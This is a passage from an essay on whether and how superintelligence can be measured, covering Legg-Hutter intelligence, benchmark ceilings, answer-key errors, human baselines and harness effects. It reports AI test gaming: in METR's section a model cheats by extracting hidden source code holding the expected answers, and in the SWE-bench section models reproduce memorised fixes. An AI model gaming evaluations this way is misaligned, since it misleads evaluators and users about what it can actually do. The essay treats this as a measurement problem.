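- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
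- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Legg and Hutter illustrate an environment with a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time, and an agent that picks randomly among zero, one and two wins a third of the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count and adjusts its guess can do better than both. Adapting in this way raises an agent's score, which covers every possible game, puzzle or problem of this form.

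An environment's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but performance on those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. A realistic simulation of a hospital would presumably need far more than 100 bits. At 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so a system could be hopeless at running hospitals and its score would barely change.

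Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this defence. The weights make most sense as probabilities. An agent that knows nothing about its world, and expects simple worlds more often than complicated ones, has reason to do well in the simple ones. But people who compare a system with humanity already know a lot about the world, such as that it contains hospitals, so they have less reason to favour simple environments.

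Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K(μ) requires finding the shortest program that generates the environment μ. Programs could be tried in order of length, but some run forever, and no general method can distinguish those from programs that are just slow. The score also sums over infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it difficult to turn into a practical test.

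The score also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure K(μ). Suppose a maze takes 10 bits to describe in one language and 12 in another, while a bargaining game takes 12 in the first and 10 in the second. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.5 in the game, and agent B earns the reverse. If these were the only environments, A would score 0.0010 and B 0.0007 in the first language. In the second language, the scores would swap.

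Measured complexity can differ by only a limited amount between any two such languages, because a program of fixed length can translate one into the other. Changing the language therefore adds only a limited number of errors when the task is to predict a sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the Legg-Hutter score has no comparable guarantee. They considered languages that give most of the weight to a world where an agent never receives reward again once it departs from some chosen behaviour, however silly.

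Depending on the machine chosen, almost any agent that a computer could run can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another.

These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one in good faith, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring the chosen machine to be easy to simulate on a reference machine, but concludes that choosing the reference machine raises the same problem. Genewein and colleagues accept that the issue may matter in practice, though they use the score only to explain what they mean and don't try to calculate it.

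The issue disappears when one agent does better than another in every environment, since it then scores higher on every machine. But no system could beat humanity in all computable environments, because some reward an agent for acting exactly as one particular person would, and that person always earns the maximum reward. Even AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. So superiority on every task is a sensible standard only for a narrower set of tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention one such set, the tasks of current and future human interest, though somebody would still have to decide what belongs in it.

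### SuperARC and flawless prediction

SuperARC, a benchmark from Hector Zenil's team at King's College London, uses related ideas about compression but sets a standard that doesn't depend on a comparison group. After the work was published in Nature Communications, Zenil told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that a superintelligence would be "flawless" at abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. He accepts that humans don't meet this standard.

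Compression links abstraction to prediction. For example, one program could print the first thousand terms of the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on from a stored list, and another could start with 2 and keep doubling. The doubling program is far shorter, and it also gives the next term. In Zenil's view, science has mostly been compression of this kind, as when astronomers replaced long lists of planetary positions with a few laws.

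King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) lists the tasks as model abstraction, inverse problems (working back from a result to what produced it), and the prediction and generation of short sequences. The team tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen, and models from Meta. The models generally produced nothing better than solutions like the first program, which just repeats the data. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones.

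Zenil told Nautilus that the models struggled when problems of the same type became slightly harder, and he concluded that they patch together things they have seen before. Gary Marcus, quoted by King's College London, thinks the results confirm that language models are not converging on anything like general intelligence.

These conclusions may not hold for newer models. King's College London announced the results in April 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading models of that time. Scores may also depend heavily on the tools and time a model is given. A model that can write and run code could search through thousands of short programs, while a model that must answer at once can't. Zenil thinks that combining language models with symbolic systems matters a great deal. He told Nautilus that such combinations had recently solved decades-old mathematical problems very creatively,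 and that language models alone had taken the field further than he expected.

Zenil's team suggests that scores declined between versions because developers optimise their models for tests designed around humans. That may be right, but a developer could also have made a model cheaper to run, or the difference could be noise. The team also has a stake in the answer, because it recommends combining machine learning with symbolic methods, and Zenil founded a company that applies what it calls superintelligence to healthcare.

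Even perfect results wouldn't settle whether a system exceeds all humans combined, because a program could excel at compressing sequences without being able to run a school. Zenil left social intelligence out of the test because he wanted to measure what is useful in science. A system could also be far better than humanity at finding short descriptions of sequences and still not be flawless. No program can find the shortest description of every sequence, for the same reason that nobody can calculate K(μ).

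### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Some critics think the comparison is misguided because intelligence is not one quantity. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a squirrel. He writes that there is no evidence for any such order, because each animal combines many kinds of thinking in its own way. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would say squirrels are smarter than people.

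This is a serious problem for any definition that needs a single number. If a system is ahead of humanity in mathematics and behind in negotiation, whether it is smarter overall may depend only on how much weight each skill is given. But a system that does better than humanity at every task is ahead, however many kinds of intelligence there are. That comparison needs no single scale, just as we can say that one person is taller, heavier and older than another without a unit that combines height, weight and age.

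Kelly also predicts that no single system will ever do everything better than people do. He argues that engineers face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This prediction is separate from the claim that the comparison is meaningless, and evidence could disprove it.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a similar argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They say humans aren't general either, and only seem so because people can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with ordinary computer programs. Evolution made people good at surviving in the physical world, and people then called that range of skills "general".

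Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain can't do well in every possible environment, but could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of the possible problems. Both sides could be right, because Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could learn without those limits. A comparison with humanity concerns people as they are, with the limits they have.

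Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. They argue that a system with a fixed budget can devote almost no effort to each task if it spreads that effort over unlimited tasks.

This is a good argument against a system that is the best possible at everything. It is much weaker against a system that only exceeds humans at everything, because human brains have limited resources too. A modern phone takes worse pictures than a modern professional camera, but it can outperform a cheap camera, a pocket calculator and a road atlas from 1990. Tasks that people care about also share a lot of structure, so learning one often helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this for tasks that resemble each other.

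The argument for specialists also depends on what counts as one system. Goldfeder and colleagues don't think the same AI should fold both proteins and laundry, but they accept combining specialists into a larger system. Genewein and colleagues would count such a collection as a single superintelligence if it met their threshold. The collection could have a specialist for every task, so the trade-off inside each specialist would matter less.

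Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. A system that scores 60 at negotiation but could reach 150 after a week's practice fails a task-by-task comparison today, though it might well meet their standard. Their definition doesn't specify how long the system may practise or which humans it has to exceed.

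## What a test with known answers can and cannot show

Most benchmarks come with an answer key written by people who knew the answers. A system that gets every question right has therefore matched what some people already knew. It would get the same score whether it was just good enough for the test or far better.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks humans can perform, because including others would be pointless. A task that everyone fails can't help rank people, but it may be the kind of task that distinguishes a superintelligence from humanity. *Measuring ASI*, an essay from early 2026, concludes that ordinary benchmarks won't work for superintelligence because people can only test for things they already know.

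This limit is a particular problem for the strict definition, which requires a system to be more capable than all humans combined. Suppose 43 mathematicians each write one problem and solve it. Each of them alone might solve only a few of the problems, but if they pool their answers they score 43 out of 43, so a system can at best tie with them.

### Why a perfect score sets no upper limit

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows how much a near-perfect score can hide. Its simplest version has one parameter for each question, the difficulty, and puts it on the same scale as the test-taker's ability:

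P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

P is the chance of a correct answer. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. The table shows the expected number of correct answers for five systems on two tests of 43 problems.

| Ability | Expected correct answers, difficulty 3 | Expected correct answers, difficulty 9 |
|---|---|---|
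| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 41.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 42.9 | 21.5 |
| 12 | 43.0 | 41.0 |

On the easier test, raising ability from 3 to 6 adds almost 20 correct answers, while raising it from 6 to 12 adds only two. Yet the system with ability 12 makes mistakes about 380 times less often than the one with ability 6. The system with ability 6 would also get a perfect score by luck about one time in eight.

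If the answer key is wrong on two of the 43 problems, a system with ability 12 loses both points and scores 41, which is the expected score for a system with ability 6 on a test with a correct key. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which system produced it.

A score of 43 out of 43 makes abilities below about 5.6 unlikely, at the 95% confidence level, but it is not evidence against any higher ability. A longer test would help a little. A system with ability 9 makes one mistake in about 400 problems and a system with ability 12 makes one in about 8,000, so a test of 10,000 problems would distinguish them if the answer key had almost no errors.

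Harder problems work much better, as the last column shows. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range with more noise. But beyond some level of difficulty, nobody knows the answers needed to score the test.

A test with known answers can still show an ability people lack if its questions are much easier to write than to answer. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask for the factors. A reader of *Measuring ASI* proposed such a question, using a number too long for any current system to factor. A system that succeeded would have done something people can't do, but this would be evidence only about factoring. A large enough quantum computer could also pass without being intelligent.

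*Measuring ASI* suggests having a superintelligence write a test for human experts. They shouldn't be able to answer it even with their usual tools, but they should be able to check the answers once they see them. The essay later added that the system must be able to solve the test without its own answer key, which rules out the prime-number trick. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tried an earlier version of the exercise, both relied on information they had hidden from the reader. Claude then gave a rule for its first puzzle and found that the first word on its own list broke the rule.

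### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may run Python code and must submit a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. A computer can therefore grade the answer without anyone reading a proof. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private so that models can't look up the solutions.

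Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, two of them public. The best model at launch was OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 6.25%, according to the Manifold prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. That is three of the 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, but it led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by only one problem, which was not a statistically significant difference, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. At that stage the test was too hard to separate the best models reliably.

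GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and held the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 55% of the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if it had memorised solutions. With so few problems, the gap could easily be due to chance.

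The answer key was a bigger problem. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported issues with two problems that had affected earlier scores; one of the issues was in the grading software. In June Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven. If the original version had marked correct answers to all 19 as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on it. The real effect was probably smaller, since some faults may not have changed the answer.

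The corrected Tier 4 set has 43 problems, 41 of them private. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. The company rounded this to 98% in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and said that the model "saturates" Tier 4. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Tier 4 reached that point in 14 months.

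One mistake in 41 problems is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.06% to 13%, at 95% confidence. In the one-parameter model, this range corresponds to an ability between 1.9 and 7.4 points above the difficulty of the problems. The next system can score only one problem higher, however much better it is.

Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks and come from different branches of mathematics, so probably no single mathematician could match this score in a reasonable time. But the mathematicians who wrote the problems would together have scored at least as well. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 problems that nobody had solved, and the model scored 3%.

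### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which range from translating an inscription in ancient Palmyrene script to counting the tendons that attach to a particular bone in a hummingbird. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. The organisers first tried each question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026).

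The organisers had already thrown out the questions that models could answer, which explains why the first scores were so low. In early 2025 GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. Because of that filter, o1's score doesn't mean that it knew only 8% of what experts know.

The filter may also concentrate mistakes in the answer key, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked wrong, so the question stays in. In an invented example, 2% of 10,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. All 200 faulty questions remain, along with 1,960 sound ones, so about 9% of the exam is faulty and a system that knew everything would score about 91%.

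By January 2026 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 38.3%, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, followed by GPT-5 with 25.3%. The best score has probably risen since. At 38.3% the exam could still separate models well, but it doesn't always rank them as other tests do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that in OpenAI's own tables the model that nearly completed Tier 4 comes last on the exam.

Full marks would show more breadth than any one person has, since nobody is an expert in both Palmyrene inscriptions and hummingbird anatomy. They would also match the combined knowledge of the 1,000 contributors. The exam's creators wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not alone suggest that a system could do research independently.

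### Which people the human score comes from

Reports of AI results often compare a model with "the human score", or human baseline, which is the score that a specified group of people reached on the same benchmark. Choosing a different group can give a very different score. The examples below come from baselines collected in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026).

| Benchmark | People | Score |
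|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Average test-taker | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Panel of test-takers | 99.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science) | People with or working on PhDs in other fields | 21.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level experts in the field | 81.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | One computer science PhD student who doesn't especially like mathematics | 40% |
| MATH | One winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
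| FrontierMath | About 40 strong undergraduates and specialists, in teams | 35% |

In an ARC-AGI-2 task, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The average test-taker solved 60% of the tasks, yet at least two people solved each one. These results are compatible because if ten people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least two succeed is 99.8%. Whether a model that scores 80% beats "the human score" therefore depends on whether that means the average person's 60% or the panel's combined 100%.

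The panel doesn't represent humanity, but a panel that scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-2 leaves eight billion people almost no room to do better. The test therefore can't distinguish a system that beats a small panel from one that beats everyone.

Group baselines also combine people in different ways, so their scores aren't comparable. The ARC-AGI-2 panel gets credit for any task that at least two members solved, while the group score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, is the majority vote of five crowd workers. On PRBench, a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, the "committee" score of 79.6% only measures how often experts agreed with one another.

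No benchmark appears to have a baseline that represents humanity working together. FrontierMath's 35% baseline is perhaps the closest, since it counts every problem that any team solved. But the teams, 40 people in all, had four and a half hours, which is 180 person-hours, or about a month of work for one person. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues' comparison group has tens of thousands of experts working for ten years.

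The answer key is a better stand-in for humanity. It records what at least one person knew, so humanity's pooled score on a test with known answers is 100% by construction, apart from mistakes in the key. No system can score higher, however capable it is.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to compare AI with individual people across the whole world's population. They rate each question by the share of people, p, who could answer it. The question's level is −log₁₀(p), so one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in 100,000 can answer a level 5 question. They also allow a base other than 10 for each ability.

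Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate p from the results of smaller groups. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's results from part of it. On ICAR, a set of reasoning questions, the typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international school test, it was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated less well with the real results (0.5 to 0.7) than the smaller groups' unadjusted results did (about 0.83). *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions*, a separate analysis that used some of their data, calls the extrapolation to the world's population too fragile for now.

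Even with perfect data, this scale would rank a system only against individual people. If the base is 10, a task that one person in eight billion could do is at level 9.9. No one could do a task that needs a large team, such as designing an airliner, alone, so the share of people is zero and the formula gives no level. The present questions stop at level 5, and about 80,000 living people could answer questions at that level, again assuming base 10.

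### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets around the ceilings of individual tests by joining many of them on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It adds a slope to the earlier formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores.

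Models don't need to have taken the same tests to be compared. Suppose every slope is 1, and model A scores 50% on test X and 27% on test Y. A's capability then equals the difficulty of X, and Y is one point harder. If model B has taken only test Y and scores 73%, it is one point above Y and so two points above A. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on test X. A chain of overlapping tests can link old and new models in this way, even after the older tests saturate.

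The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty, for example, would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's guide to the index calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and says there is no maximum. A model at 160 is ahead of one at 150, but the scores don't measure how either compares with people.

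It is hard to add people to the scale. In General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, researchers entered groups of people as if they were models. With all the benchmarks included, the average human ranked above the experts. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which AI models do poorly, so their scores counted for more. Experts had mostly taken difficult science tests and lost marks on them. After removing eight benchmarks, the researchers got a sensible order, with domain experts at 2.54 on the original scale, GPT-5 at 2.81 and committees of experts at 2.97.

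The lab's later version, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, replaces the single scale with four. In August 2026 the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, but only around the level of a skilled generalist on abstract puzzles and long practical tasks. The data cover only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The method also assumes that a committee is at least as good as any of its members at everything, but Torrance's air crews sometimes rejected a correct answer from their gunner.

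A committee of experts still falls far short of humanity as a whole, and the answer key again limits how far the scale can be extended. If humanity's pooled score is 100% on every benchmark, no finite capability value fits, because the formula approaches 100% without ever reaching it. Epoch AI avoids infinite values by treating a perfect score as 99.9%, but the result then depends on each benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI and a coding test called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A perfect score would put humanity at about 178 based on ARC-AGI and 232 based on WeirdML.

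Neither number would describe humanity, and Epoch AI's rules would exclude both. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Humanity would have none in that range. A system that scored above 90% on every available benchmark would also have no ECI score until somebody wrote harder tests.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful, because results on one reveal something about results on others. Ho and colleagues' single capability number accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. There are exceptions, such as Claude models, which tend to do better than predicted on coding and worse on questions that involve images. Some agreement between the benchmarks is also expected, because many of them cover mathematics and reasoning.

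The number also correlates with a measure outside the benchmarks it comes from. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in these time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while a typical single benchmark accounts for 62%. METR's tasks are tests too, so this doesn't prove that models do equally well in ordinary work, but it does make it unlikely that the scores reflect only practice at particular tests.

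*Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* finds steady improvement in 21 models on every ability it could measure, including those in which they started out weak. This is evidence against the idea that developers are raising a few well-known scores without improving anything else. The analysis covers only text questions answered without outside tools and excludes the Claude models.

Benchmarks are also better at refuting claims about superintelligence than at confirming them. Suppose a system that exceeds all humans combined would have a 99% chance of passing some test, and one that only matches experts would have a 90% chance. A pass would multiply the odds in favour of the stronger claim by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, while a failure would multiply them by 0.01/0.10, a tenfold reduction.

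Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 38.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, which was low enough to rule out the claim that it exceeded all humans combined. Even if a quarter of the answer key were wrong, a system that knew everything the contributors knew would have scored about 75%. A poor harness can also lower a score, so testers should rule that out first. Most definitions require superiority on only "virtually all" tasks, so a failure counts for less when the tasks are trivial. But if a system with good tools can't answer questions across many subjects that people have already answered, it doesn't exceed all of humanity, even if it outperforms people at other tasks.

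## Why benchmark scores and practical results differ

A model that passes 80% of the tasks on a programming benchmark won't necessarily do 80% of a programmer's work. To conclude that it will, we have to assume that the tasks measure programming, that the grading is right, and that the model will have similar tools and memory at work. We also have to assume that a passing answer is good enough to use, and that more good code leads to more finished software. Researchers have recently found problems with each of these assumptions.

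### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people use it to measure. For example, the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still make mistakes with larger numbers, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Measuring what Matters* (2025).

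A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. For 27%, the creators chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, even though a score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

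These percentages are rough, since reviewers who checked the same benchmark agreed only moderately. The review also stops in 2024, before the hardest current tests existed.

One way to check construct validity is to measure how scores on different tests correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlates with a reading test as strongly as with other mathematics tests, it may mostly measure how well models read the questions.

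On this view, Ho and colleagues' finding that one number accounts for 81% of the variation in benchmark scores supports convergent validity. But the finding could mean either that models have a strong general ability or that the tests don't separate abilities well.

### Faulty and leaked tasks in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a problem that programmers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix. To pass, it must change the code so that it satisfies tests the model can't see.

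In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. Others checked for extra features that nobody had asked for.

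If those 82 tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a model close to perfect would have scored only slightly higher than the best existing one.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The projects are public, and developers often train models on public code. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem report for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the model's written reasoning shows it had memorised from the project's release notes. The two errors don't cancel out, because a model that has seen the answer can pass a faulty task that would reject another model's valid fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark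 "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks can't be solved as written.

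If 30% of the coding benchmark's tasks are broken, only 70% are sound. The best model passed 80.3%, so at least a tenth of all the tasks must be broken ones that it passed. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that they accept an incomplete fix. Models may also have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

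### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Even when the tasks are sound, the harness (the software that runs a model on the test) can change the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested about 500 members of the public and says humans can solve every game. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that every leading AI model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

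The scoring made low scores more likely because it squares a model's efficiency relative to people. If a person needs 10 moves and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%, even though it finished.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score came from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without them.

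News outlets compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's score came from the standard harness and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. In July, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations made a similar difference.

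ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the other to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has argued that elaborate harnesses contain human intelligence that the model merely executes. This is a good objection to a harness that includes hints about the games, but it is weaker against one that only preserves the model's earlier reasoning, since people also remember their reasoning between moves. The 99.9% is therefore probably the better guide to what Astra can do.

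With the memory features, Astra at maximum effort also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### METR's time horizon and the treatment of cheating

METR's time horizons also depend on how the results are scored. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take skilled people between a few minutes and about a day. It uses the model's success rates on short and long tasks to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, and calls this the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model may finish in ten minutes.

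In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's capability depends heavily on how it treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
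| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Someone who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that copies the expected answers is useless to them. But that rule may be too harsh as a measure of ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating would inflate the estimate if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't do. It also left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

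METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A horizon of 270 hours would in any case be an extrapolation from much shorter tasks, and from software to other kinds of work.

### Work that passes the test but not the reviewer

An answer can pass a sound test and still be unusable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), open-source maintainers reviewed code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects examined 296 contributions. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

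The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and got only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the result shows a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

A gap between benchmark scores and practical results can have at least three causes. Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads scans as accurately as its best radiologist on a benchmark, but patients wait as long as before. The system may lack the ability to read real scans as well as it reads those in the benchmark. It may read real scans perfectly, but there may be a bottleneck because each report waits a week for a doctor's signature. Or the staff may not have adapted, and may still be sending it one scan at a time without the patient's history. Field studies provide some evidence for each explanation.

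### More code, but few extra releases

The clearest evidence for a bottleneck comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable because many developers who seem not to use AI use it privately.

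The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
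| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a weak-link model, in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for extra review.

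With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, a single stage in such a model looks like this:

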